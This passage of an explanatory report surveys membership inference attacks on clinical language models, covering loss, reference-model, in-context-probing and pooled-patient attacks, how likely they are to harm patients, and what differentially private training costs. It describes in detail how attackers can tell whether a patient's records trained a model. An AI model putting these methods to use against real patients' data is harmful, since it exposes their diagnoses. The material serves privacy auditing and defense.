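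The auditor can then train a word-counting classifier on most of the records and test it on the rest. Its AUC should be near 0.5, and it should identify about 1 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate. If it does much better, members and non-members differ, and the attack's results are hard to interpret.

### Weak attacks can make a leaky model look safe

ClinicalBERT is also the best medical example of the opposite error, underestimating memorization. Early probes of these models had not revealed sensitive data, and some researchers concluded that models of this type memorized little. Mireshghallah and colleagues then attacked the same models using a reference model trained on biomedical research texts, which raised the AUC from 0.662 to 0.900. At a 10 percent false-positive rate, their attack identified 79.2 percent of member passages, compared with 15.6 percent for the loss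 attack. Using a general-purpose BERT as the reference still gave an AUC of 0.883.

The passages were only 20 to 60 tokens long. With 10 to 20 tokens, the loss attack scored 0.516, barely better than guessing, while the reference attack scored 0.830 on the same model, so testing with the loss attack alone would have understated the risk.

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek and colleagues tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about coded hospital records. They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from its evaluation data, all based on de-identified MIMIC-IV records. The loss averaged 1.962 on the training pairs and 2.216 on the evaluation pairs, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 14 and 11 percent.

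That gap was too small relative to the variation between records to identify many members. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.539. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, it caught 1.46 percent of members, flagging 146 members and 100 non-members. Min-K% did slightly worse, and the best version of Min-K%++ reached an AUC of 0.549.

The team also had ChatGPT reword the questions and answers, since an outsider would rarely have the exact training text. The attack worked just as well, with an AUC of 0.540 and 1.59 percent of members identified. This may mean that Llemr retained some of the records' content, not just their wording. But a small difference in subject matter between the training and evaluation questions could produce the same result, and the paper reports no model-free check to rule this out.

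Nemecek and colleagues describe Llemr as partly resistant to standard attacks. Their results support that description for the attacks they tried, but do not establish that Llemr is safe. The team had the model from before fine-tuning, a natural reference model, but reported no attack that used it. They acknowledge that they did not train comparison models. Similar caution applies to Tonekaboni and colleagues' finding of no significant difference for EHRMamba2.

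### Stronger attacks on medical text

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) has a much cleaner design. The team fully fine-tuned small language models for two epochs on 80 percent of each dataset and drew the non-members from the rest. Two of the datasets were medical, though neither contains hospital charts. HealthCareMagic consists of medical questions and answers, and MedInstruct consists of medical instructions and responses.

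One attack relies on a model gaining less from further training on records it has already learned from. When researchers gave a fine-tuned model a little more training on a mixture of records, its loss fell by an average of 0.125 on records already used to train it and 0.368 on the others. An outsider cannot retrain a hosted model, so the attack imitates an extra training step with a prompt. It places a similar example, or an altered version of the record's own answer, before the record and measures how much the model's prediction improves. A large improvement suggests that the record was not used in training.

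The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. "Caught" means the percentage of members found at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

| Attack | HealthCareMagic, AUC | HealthCareMagic, caught | MedInstruct, AUC | MedInstruct, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, no model | 0.485 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 1.4 |
| Loss | 0.770 | 4.2 | 0.907 | 26.6 |
| Min-K% | 0.837 | 4.6 | 0.907 | 28.8 |
| Reference model trained on similar data | 0.870 | 1.2 | 0.902 | 16.6 |
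| In-context probing | 0.942 | 17.2 | 0.959 | 32.6 |

The word-counting classifier did no better than chance, so the other results reflect what the models retained. The loss attack caught over six times as many members on MedInstruct as on HealthCareMagic. One likely reason is that HealthCareMagic's records vary more in difficulty, since correcting for difficulty with a reference model raised the AUC there but not on MedInstruct. An auditor who used the loss attack only on HealthCareMagic would have found a modest leak and missed the much larger one on MedInstruct.

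The HealthCareMagic columns also show why AUC is a poor guide. The trained reference model raised the AUC from 0.770 to 0.870 but caught fewer members at the strict threshold. These low rates are somewhat fragile, because one experiment in the study used 500 non-members, so 1 percent is just five records.

Hiding the model's probabilities may not prevent such attacks. Lu and colleagues adapted their method to a model that returns only text by using a second model to estimate the probabilities. The AUC on HealthCareMagic fell only from 0.942 to 0.914. They did not report how many members this version identified at a low false-positive rate, which would better measure the danger to individual patients.

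*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) combines the ideas behind Min-K% and the reference model. The attack takes the 20 to 30 tokens that were hardest for the fine-tuned model to predict and calculates the fraction to which that model gave a higher probability than the original model did. If fine-tuning raised the probability of 22 of the 25 hardest tokens in Nora's note, her score is 0.88. A note that the model was never trained on might score 0.60, because fine-tuning also teaches the model the general style of clinical notes.

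The team fine-tuned several models for one epoch on half of each dataset, the members, and used the other half as non-members. On Clinicalnotes, a public set of clinical notes, the attack caught 42.5 percent of Llama-3.2-1B's members at 1 percent false positives, and the loss attack caught 31.5 percent. On Asclepius, a set of synthetic notes, the attack caught 8.2 percent and the loss attack 2.3 percent. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, leaked less, at 5.2 percent on Clinicalnotes and 1.8 percent on Asclepius.

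These rates are high for one pass through the data, but they vary too much for a single figure to represent medical models in general. They also come from public or synthetic text, so they show that ordinary fine-tuning can cause leakage but don't measure how much any hospital's model leaks.

### Why fine-tuning leaks more than pretraining

The strongest recent results on general text support the same conclusion. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) examines only the tokens where the model's top prediction is wrong. In the earlier example, the model's top prediction for Nora's fall was "a ladder", but it gave "the stage" a probability of 30 percent. If the original model gave "the stage" only 1 percent, the increase is a strong sign that the note was in the training data.

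Their attack divides the sum of the increases in log-probability at these positions by the sum of the decreases. If the changes in Nora's note are +3.4, +0.6 and −0.4, the score is 4.0 / 0.4 = 10. For an unseen note with changes of +0.5, +0.3, −0.6 and −0.4, the score is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. The attacker needs only the original model and the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and runs each model once per record.

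The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three epochs. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the attack identified 66.3 percent of the texts used in training, compared with 17.5 percent for the best earlier method. At a 0.1 percent rate, it identified 14.0 percent, compared with 1.8 percent. When they fully fine-tuned the larger Llama-2-7B on news articles, the attack identified 99.0 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate, but far less when they fine-tuned with LoRA. They tested the version of each model that performed best on separate validation text, so overtraining alone does not explain the leak.

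In Jawad and colleagues' comparisons, this attack often beat their own, especially at low false-positive rates, although theirs had the higher AUC for Llama-3.2-1B on Clinicalnotes. An audit that relies on one attack, even a recent one, can therefore understate the leak.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether attacks on models pretrained on vast collections of text failed because the attacks were weak or because there was little to find. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 comparison models per target. They trained each model on a random half of a large pool of web text, so the same set of models could serve as a comparison for every document.

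Even this compute-heavy attack reached an AUC of at most 0.699 on models trained with one pass through a dataset of the usual size. For the largest model, the AUC was 0.553. Using 256 comparison models instead of 128 improved the AUC by only 0.2 percent, so more computing power would probably not have made the attack much more accurate.

The most likely explanation is how much of the training each record accounts for. If a practice fine-tunes a model on 10,000 notes for three epochs, each note makes up a ten-thousandth of the data and updates the weights three times. A web page in a pretraining set of a billion pages updates them once, and updates from millions of other pages then undo much of its effect. Timing also matters. Hayes and colleagues found that documents from late in training were easier to identify, and Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning with a constant learning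 rate.

Of the factors that make training records easier to identify, repetition has the clearest experimental support. Hayes and colleagues trained one model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The attack's AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. For a larger model, it rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. But at the strictest thresholds, the attack sometimes identified fewer members after later epochs than after earlier ones.

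The evidence on dataset size alone is less consistent. Among models trained for a single pass over their data, leakage peaked at about a million documents and was lower for much smaller and much larger sets. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) attacked a model that assigns diagnosis codes to de-identified MIMIC-III notes and reached an AUC of 0.79 with the full training set. The attack weakened with fewer or shorter notes, but the model also became worse at assigning codes. A small hospital therefore can't assume that its size makes its model leak more or less. The number of times the model is trained on each note deserves more attention.

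The attacks are also less reliable for individuals than their average results suggest. Hayes and colleagues retrained the same kind of model with the documents in a different order and found that the attack's classification of many documents switched between "member" and "non-member". A hospital that retrains its model needs to repeat the audit, because different patients may be exposed.

A membership score also does not show which records someone could extract. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked highest, 713 were members, but even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. Maricato found the reverse with the open model Pythia-6.9B. On a random split of its training data, the membership scores he tested were not significantly better than a blind guess. Yet when he prompted the model with 500 documents that contained an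 identifier such as an email address, it reproduced the exact identifier for 83 of them. It did not reproduce these identifiers when he used the opening of a different document, so they were not just common strings.

### Using all of a patient's notes

Most of these tests score one piece of text at a time, but Nora has fourteen notes. An attacker who has all of them can average their scores, which cancels some of the random variation and keeps any small advantage from training.

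The broad attack in the invented table has an AUC of 0.60 for a single note. If the random errors in the scores for a patient's fourteen notes were independent, averaging the scores would raise the AUC to 0.83. The share of members detected at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would rise from 0.3 to 4 percent. In practice, a patient's notes contain the same copied passages and reflect the same doctor's habits, so the errors tend to be in the same direction. If the correlation between the errors were 0.2, averaging would raise the AUC to about 0.69.

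*Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) found in two sets of clinical records that averaging over an admission revealed more than scoring single samples, and averaging over everything from one patient revealed still more. For ClinicalBERT, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that pooling a patient's notes raised the AUC of the weaker loss attack from 0.662 to 0.915, and that of the reference attack from 0.900 to 0.992. Few outsiders have a patient's whole chart, but an insurer or another clinic might.

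Averaging a patient's scores can also hide a leak. If a model memorized only the note about the wedding, thirteen ordinary scores will dilute that note's high score. An auditor should therefore look at each patient's highest score as well as the average.

Pooling helps less when a model saw the text only once, because each passage gives only a small advantage. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) combined scores from long documents and found that results were barely distinguishable from chance for collections of a few dozen documents, but much better for collections of 500 or more. At that scale, an attacker learns that a developer used a hospital's archive, but not that it used Nora's chart in particular.

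Llemr falls somewhere between these cases, and nobody has published a patient-level attack on it. Nemecek and colleagues scored each question-and-answer pair separately. They plan to ask new questions about the same patients, such as how their laboratory results changed over time or how long they took a drug, to see whether the model retained more of a patient's history than the original pairs contained.

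## When does a successful attack harm a patient?

Suppose an attack correctly identifies Nora's record as training data. If the developer trained the model on every patient at a large hospital, the attacker learns that she has been a patient there. If the developer used only patients of an HIV clinic, the attacker learns that she has HIV. Researchers mostly agree about these two extremes, but disagree about how often real attacks resemble the second one and how sure an attacker must be before the attack harms a patient.

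### What membership gives away

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) warned that membership in the training data of a disease-related model can reveal that a patient has the disease. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. One published model predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer, so everyone in its training data had cancer. Knolle, Menten and colleagues accept that membership in a dataset drawn from the general population may be harmless.

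*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) points out that many other attacks build on membership inference, so a successful membership attack can also be a sign of worse leaks. Suppose an attacker has all of Nora's record except her HIV status. They can write one version with HIV and one without, and see which the model treats more like training data. This could work on a hospital-wide model too, so a general cohort is not always safe. A membership signal is a good reason to test for extraction, although Hayes and colleagues' results showed that it does not predict whether extraction will succeed.

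The description of that two-version attack comes from *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* by Domingo-Ferrer (2025), a skeptic who also criticized the Census Bureau's reconstruction. Domingo-Ferrer imagines that Alice attacks a model to learn about her neighbor Neil. If the training data covers only part of the population, the record she matches may belong to someone else who shares the facts she knows about Neil, so he can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data covers everyone, Alice already knows that Neil is in it.

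This argument works when Alice knows only a few facts, but it is much weaker when she has fourteen clinical notes or a chest X-ray, which fit only one person. Domingo-Ferrer also makes an exception for training data in which everybody has the same disease.

But an attacker with fourteen notes may have little left to learn, as Ghassemi argued about attackers who need a dozen laboratory results. To test how much this matters, Knolle and colleagues gave their attack only part of each emergency department record, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack became less accurate overall, but some patients remained highly vulnerable.

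### How far a flag should move an attacker's belief

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a person has HIV after an attack flags their record:

P(HIV | flag) = P(flag | HIV) × P(HIV) / P(flag).

Suppose a town has 100,000 people, 400 of whom have HIV. One developer trains a model on data from 200 patients of the town's HIV clinic. Another trains a model on data from 20,000 patients of the general hospital, 160 of whom have HIV, twice the town's rate.

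The example takes realistic attack rates from Askari and Golnari (2026), *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They trained small classifiers on top of chest X-ray foundation models and attacked them with the likelihood-ratio method. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attack identified between 0.5 and 12.4 percent of members, depending on the model and dataset.

The stronger attack on the clinic's model produces about 25 correct flags and 100 false ones from the rest of the town. A stranger who attacks a random resident and gets a flag should therefore raise their belief that this person has HIV from 0.4 percent to 20 percent. A relative who has noticed Nora's evening tablets might start at 20 percent. The table gives both people's belief after a flag.

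| Training data | Attack | Stranger, starting at 0.4% | Relative, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV clinic | Catches 12.4% of members | 20% | 94% |
| HIV clinic | Catches 0.5% of members | 1.2% | 43% |
| General hospital | Catches 12.4% of members | 0.8% | 33% |
| General hospital | Catches 0.5% of members | 0.6% | 27% |

Even a perfect attack on the hospital's model would leave the relative about 33 percent sure that the patient has HIV, because most of the hospital's patients do not have it. If an attack on the clinic's model flags the patient, someone who already suspected HIV can be nearly certain.

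However, the stronger attack misses seven out of eight members. If it does not flag Nora, the relative's belief falls only from 20 to 19 percent. The relative would therefore learn almost nothing from most attempts, even if Nora were in the data.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) sets a stricter standard for a genuine threat. The data must be able to reveal something sensitive. The model must be competitive and not overfitted, meaning it does not perform much better on its training data than on new data. The attack must be practical to run, and at least 95 percent of its flags must be correct when one person in ten is a member. The review found that the leading attacks on classifiers did not meet these conditions on realistic models and data.

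For 95 percent of its flags to be correct, an attack must flag members 171 times as often as non-members. The stronger attack in the table flags them 124 times as often, so about 93 percent of its flags would be correct. Nora could still plausibly deny being in the clinic's data by the 95 percent standard. That standard is reasonable for proof, but a relative or an employer may treat her differently on much weaker evidence.

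*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) raises a different objection, about how researchers test these attacks. If a model's training data contains only people with lung cancer, the usual test takes its non-members from other people with lung cancer. Everyone in the test has the disease, so a correct guess about membership reveals no diagnosis.

This is a fair criticism of the test, but a real attacker may not know whether the target is ill. Auditors of a disease-specific model should therefore also measure false positives among people without the disease. The rates in the table come from other X-ray patients, and the rate for the rest of a town could be quite different.

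### Pooled DNA and the NIH

Geneticists had a similar argument in 2008. They had published how common each genetic variant was among their studies' participants, at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. Researchers assumed that pooling the data hid individual participants.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it did not. At each position, they calculated

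D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|,

where Y is the variant's frequency in one person's own DNA (0, 0.5 or 1), P is its frequency in a reference population, and M is its frequency in the pool. A positive D means that the person looks more like the pool than like the population.

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 30 percent in the population and Nora carries two copies. If she joins a study of 1,000 people, she raises the expected frequency in the pool to 30.07 percent, which makes D about 0.0007. Chance alone typically moves the pool's frequency by a percentage point, so this position alone can't show whether she took part. But averaging over 500,000 positions can shrink the random error by a factor of up to about 700, which makes her presence detectable. In laboratory mixtures, the team detected people who had contributed less than 0.1 percent of the DNA.

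The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) moved these summary results from open to controlled access in 2008, even though an attacker would first need the person's own genetic data. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* reports that the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, also tightened access.

The NIH reversed most of this ten years later. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, explained that the agency knew of no case of anyone matching a person to a study this way, apart from research demonstrations. Meanwhile, other groups had published more and more summary results, so the restriction alone can't explain the lack of cases.

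The NIH kept controls for sensitive studies, such as studies of isolated communities or stigmatizing traits. The submitting institution decides which studies qualify, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018). The attack still worked in 2018, but by then the NIH based access on what membership in a particular study would reveal. The same approach would treat the HIV clinic's model differently from the general hospital's.

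NIH has been more cautious about generative AI. In 2025, it temporarily paused sharing of generative models trained on its controlled-access human genomic data, because the models might memorize and leak the data. In a proposal that December, NIH (2025) still gave genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need controls.

### Comparing models with and without the patient

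A patient can be harmed by information that does not come from her own record. In Dwork's example, a smoker named Mary pays more for insurance after a study links smoking to cancer, and she would have paid more whether or not she took part. If that counted as a breach of privacy, almost any useful medical finding would count as one too.

This distinction may not comfort patients much. If a model infers that Nora has HIV from her list of drugs, she is exposed to anyone who has the list, whether or not the developer used her record. She would need limits on who may make such inferences and what they may do with them, since deleting her record would not help.

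This argument leads to a counterfactual test, which compares the model with one trained without the patient's record. If both models reveal the same thing about Nora, it did not come from her record. One pair of models is not enough, though, because two training runs also differ by chance.

In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. For every patient, about 100 models were trained on the earlier records and about 100 were not. As a check, the team also split the models at random and found no significant differences between the two groups for any record.

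Few developers could train a large foundation model 200 times. They can instead use similar patients kept out of training, or plant artificial details. Stibbe and colleagues gave patients in the training data random labels that no medical pattern could predict. Their model retained a weak trace of the labels, detectable across the group. This shows some memorization, but they caution that it does not establish that their original model leaked clinical information.

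The developer also has to remove everything about the patient. If Nora is registered twice, or her sister's chart describes a hereditary illness they share, a model "without Nora" may still contain information about her.

Knolle and colleagues used their 200 models to look for a harm that can occur without an attacker. In their example, a patient has three normal heart tracings in the training data and later returns with a heart attack. A model that has memorized those normal tracings may give the heart attack a lower probability. In simulations with real records, models missed significantly more new conditions in patients whose earlier records they had been trained on. When a patient's health had not changed, the same models looked more accurate than they should have.

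For some records, the predicted probability of a condition changed by more than 70 percentage points. The effect occasionally persisted for over 25 years, but it was usually small. With a random forest model for emergency records, 2.25 percent of later records showed a significant change, compared with 0.04 percent for logistic regression.

The number of missed diagnoses was modest, even though the team had enriched the data with new conditions. The models were diagnostic classifiers, so the result may not apply to foundation models. Still, it gives developers a reason to care about memorization even if they think attacks are unlikely.

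### Who is most exposed

"Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. In the earlier of the two studies, on unequal risks, Knolle and colleagues attacked diagnostic models trained on seven clinical datasets. Overall, the attacks did not do much better than guessing. But when the researchers scored each patient separately across 200 models, the attacks' AUC was close to 1 for a few patients.

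The team calls an AUC of 0.95 or more near-perfect, which is somewhat generous. If the scores are bell-shaped and equally spread, an attacker who accepts 1 percent false positives would detect a patient with an AUC of 0.95 only about half the time. The share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose sharply with model size. For a set of skin images, it went from zero with a small network to about one in ten with a large one, which also made better diagnoses.

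Unusual patients are more exposed because the model has few similar records to learn from, so it has to rely on their own records to predict them. A routine X-ray hardly changes the model, which can learn to predict it from thousands of others. Patients with rare diseases are therefore more exposed, as are very old patients if the dataset contains few of them, though there is little evidence on age.

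Among the 1 percent of mammograms most vulnerable to attack, findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common as in the whole dataset. The model predicted only breast density, and its developers never gave it these findings. In the emergency records, the most vulnerable 1 percent included 2.3 times the expected share of patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, and 1.3 times the expected share of Black patients. Small groups tended to be overrepresented, but group size explained only part of the pattern.

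Askari and Golnari removed information about sex, race and age from a model, but leakage did not change. Having an unusual image predicted which patients were vulnerable, but how strongly the model encoded these demographic traits did not.

Patients with many images seemed more exposed in the audit, largely because it scored each patient by their most vulnerable image. Even if the scores were pure noise, a patient with one image would have a 1 percent chance of having an image in the top 1 percent, and a patient with fourteen would have a 13 percent chance. Some of the extra risk can still be real, since pooling a patient's notes made attacks on ClinicalBERT much more accurate. An auditor can separate the two effects by comparing members with non-members who have the same number of records.

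Unusual people are also easier to identify once their data has leaked. Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues, in *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, give the example of a man in an anonymized dataset whose sex, birth year, marital status and postcode district are known. The estimated chance of identifying him is 6 percent if he has never married and 93 percent if he is in a same-sex partnership.

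### Has anyone been harmed?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a patient harmed by information extracted from a medical model's weights. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), refers to "actual privacy breaches", but the event it describes is Knolle and colleagues' research on unequal risks, in which the researchers themselves carried out the attacks.

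Ordinary data breaches are much better documented than attacks on models. According to MIT News, the US health department recorded 747 breaches in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people. Hospitals can often detect a break-in, but not an attack on downloaded model weights. Patients rarely know which models were trained on their data, so they have little chance of tracing a leak to one. If a model misses a diagnosis because it has memorized the patient as healthy, the mistake will look like an ordinary error.

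How much we can infer from the lack of known cases depends on how likely each case is to become public. If N patients have been harmed and each case has an independent chance q of becoming public, the chance that none does is (1 − q)^N. For 20 patients, that chance is 67 percent if q is 2 percent and about one in a million if q is 50 percent.

We can therefore be fairly confident that nobody has published thousands of patients' notes taken from a model, because people would have noticed. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that no relative has attacked one model once. If Nora's brother-in-law learned about her HIV that way, she would probably suspect somebody at the practice of gossiping.

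## What does differentially private training guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differentially private training limits even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test of a finished model can do. It works by adding noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

### Clipping and noise

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software computes a gradient from a batch of records. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each trainable weight, that shows how to change the weights to predict those records better. The software then moves the weights slightly in that direction.

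Private training, known as DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes this step. The software now does the following:

1. It picks the batch at random, so every note has the same small chance of being in it.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each note.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking it to a length of C if it is longer than that.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size.

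For a batch of b notes with gradients g₁ to g_b, the weights move according to

(1/b) × [Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise],

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of a gradient. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC, and σ is called the noise multiplier.

Suppose C and σ are both 1. Nora's March note is unusual, so its gradient might have a length of 12, which clipping reduces to 1. The noise in that direction is typically as large as her note's contribution, so the update barely shows whether her note was in the batch. But if 1,000 notes link antiretroviral drugs to HIV, their clipped gradients can add up to a length of 1,000, and the noise is small by comparison. Private training therefore works best with large batches and patterns that many patients share.

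Each step still reveals a little, and someone who combined thousands of noisy updates could average out much of the noise. A program called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all steps to get the final ε. For example, Jawad and colleagues trained GPT-2 privately on 15,000 clinical notes for 11,250 steps, averaging four notes per batch. A noise multiplier of 0.40 gave an ε of 6.37, and a multiplier of 0.78 gave an ε of 0.22.

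The developer must also choose C, σ and other settings, and every trial run on patient data uses up more of the privacy budget. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) used a second program to adjust C and σ during training. They tested it on text generated from 101,766 hospital encounters of patients with diabetes. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 5.4 percent lower on average than with other private methods. However, the second program reads the training loss and the gradient lengths before noise is added. Unless the privacy accounting includes those readings, the true ε is higher than the stated one.

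### The limit on an attacker

The definition of differential privacy leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of all possible models that would make the attacker say "Nora's note was in the training data". If the developer left her note out, the chance of producing a model in S is the attacker's false-positive rate. If the developer included it, that chance is the true-positive rate. Putting S into the definition gives

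true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The middle column of this table applies the formula to an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, with δ set at one in 100,000:

| ε | Most members an attacker can catch, from ε and δ alone | Most members an attacker can catch, from the full curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 40% | 3.8% |
| 8 | no useful limit | 7.8% |

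At ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298 percent, which rules out nothing. The limits in the right-hand column are much lower because a training run satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once. Each pair sets a limit on the attacker, and the lowest one applies.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, recommend summarizing all these limits in one number, μ. It means that the attacker's task is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centers are μ apart. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the limit becomes

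true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ).

The right-hand column uses their conversion, in which ε = 2 corresponds to μ = 0.50 and ε = 8 to μ = 1.67. In one real training run they examined, going by ε and δ alone, an attacker with a 10 percent false positive rate could catch up to 99.95 percent of members. The full curve lowered that limit to 61 percent.

They also warn against comparing ε values that use different δ. An ε of 8 with δ at one in a billion can be stricter than an ε of 6 with δ at one in 100,000. Values of μ are always comparable, and free software computes them in seconds. The 2020 census noise has a μ of 2.7, which limits the same attacker to about 35 percent, although its ε suggested almost no protection.

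Calculating μ from a published ε and δ requires knowing how the developer trained the model. Gomez and colleagues found that the bell-curve summary fits DP-SGD closely when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. With less noise, the developer should check the fit or publish the whole curve.

The same curve limits how well an attacker can guess what a record contains. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of guessing a detail of Nora's note from a model trained without it. Training on the note with ε = 2 raises that chance to at most 3.4 percent.

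### One note or a whole patient

These limits apply to whatever the developer chose as the privacy unit. If the unit is a note, the guarantee compares a model trained on all of Nora's notes with a model trained on all but one. Removing her completely means removing all fourteen of her notes, and each removal can change the probability of a result by up to a factor of e^ε. Her ε is therefore fourteen times as large, so ε = 2 per note becomes ε = 28 for Nora, which allows the probability to change by a factor of more than a trillion. The full curve also shows little protection for her, since μ rises from 0.5 to 7 and an attacker could in principle detect over 99.9 percent of such patients.

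A developer can protect whole patients by combining the gradients from all of each patient's notes and clipping the total. This lowers accuracy because there are fewer patients than notes. Ronaghi and colleagues had about fourteen notes per patient. If a batch contains the same share of the data, it has about one-fourteenth as many clipped gradients, so the noise is about fourteen times as large relative to the batch's maximum contribution. The developer could instead train on only a few notes from each patient, but the model would then learn nothing from the rest.

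Some guarantees don't cover a whole note. The guarantee for Google's language model VaultGemma applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The average MIMIC-III discharge summary is about 3,000 tokens long, so it would fill about three sequences. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

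### Coding diagnoses

*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) provides the clearest medical evidence on the drawbacks of differentially private training. Dufour and Duncan trained models to read MIMIC-III discharge summaries and assign codes from the 50 most common diagnoses, as hospitals do for billing. They fine-tuned each final billion-parameter model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The privacy guarantee applied to individual notes.

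They compared three private methods. In direct training, they applied DP-SGD to the model itself. In the synthetic-data method, they privately trained a larger model to write discharge summaries for given codes, then trained the final model on 44,778 of these synthetic summaries. This second step uses no extra privacy budget because it involves no real records, and the larger model's privacy guarantee covers anything computed from its output.

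Distillation adds another private model, which scores each code for every invented note. The final model, or student, learns to reproduce those scores. For a note with the code for heart failure, it also learns how likely the other 49 codes are. The two larger models, the teachers, each use half of the privacy budget.

The table shows micro-F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

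| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct private training | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Private synthetic notes | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Private distillation | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The non-private model scored 0.52. Dufour and Duncan describe the best private result, from distillation at ε = 6, as 63 percent of that, which is a little generous. The notes have about 4.5 of the 50 codes on average, so a program that assigned all 50 codes to every note would score about 0.17. Distillation kept less than half of the non-private model's improvement over that baseline.

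Synthetic notes did badly at every privacy budget, probably because a noisy generator prompted for a note about kidney failure often produces one that doesn't mention it, so the final model learns from a wrong label. Distillation avoids some of these errors because a teacher trained on real notes scores what the synthetic note contains. At ε = 2, however, splitting the budget left both teachers too weak, and direct training did better. Distillation also took 38 to 49 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5 to 10 for direct private training and 3 for training without privacy.

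Privacy may not explain the whole drop from 0.52. Dufour and Duncan used a different optimization method for the non-private model, did little tuning, and ran each experiment once. All the models also read only the first 512 tokens of each note, about 17 percent of the text.

Dufour and Duncan's membership attack had an AUC of about 0.5 against every private model and 0.57 against the non-private one. This is weak evidence of safety because the attack used only five simple features of the model's output, such as its loss and confidence, and no reference model. They also split the notes by admission instead of by patient, so the same patient could be in both groups, which can hide leakage. The attack found no difference between ε = 2 and ε = 6, but it was only slightly better than chance even against the non-private model.

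### A chatbot that seemed to lose little

Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Bhujel fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations between doctors and patients, then trained it further to prefer doctors' answers to those written by a language model. Both stages used DP-SGD, with a total ε between 1 and 7.

Bhujel scored the models on how closely their answers resembled real doctors' answers, using ROUGE-L to measure shared wording and BERTScore to measure similar meaning. With private fine-tuning at ε = 7, the models scored 0.154 on ROUGE-L and 0.833 on BERTScore, compared with 0.163 and 0.829 without privacy. The differences were not statistically significant.

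Before any fine-tuning, the model had a BERTScore of 0.830. A measure that gives the same result before and after training can't show how much of the training's benefit was lost. The model could already write fluent medical English, and fluency raises text-similarity scores even if the diagnosis is wrong. In Dufour and Duncan's task, by contrast, the model had to learn from the notes which of 50 codes to assign, and every wrong code lowered the score.

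Bhujel also tested the models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". This table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | All questions | Questions where the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 64.2 | 52.6 |
| Private, across all budgets | 53.4 to 55.4 | 4.6 to 12.7 |

The original model answered "yes" to nearly everything. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected this, but private fine-tuning mostly did not. Private training therefore erased the whole gain in accuracy on this test. The similarity scores did not show this loss.

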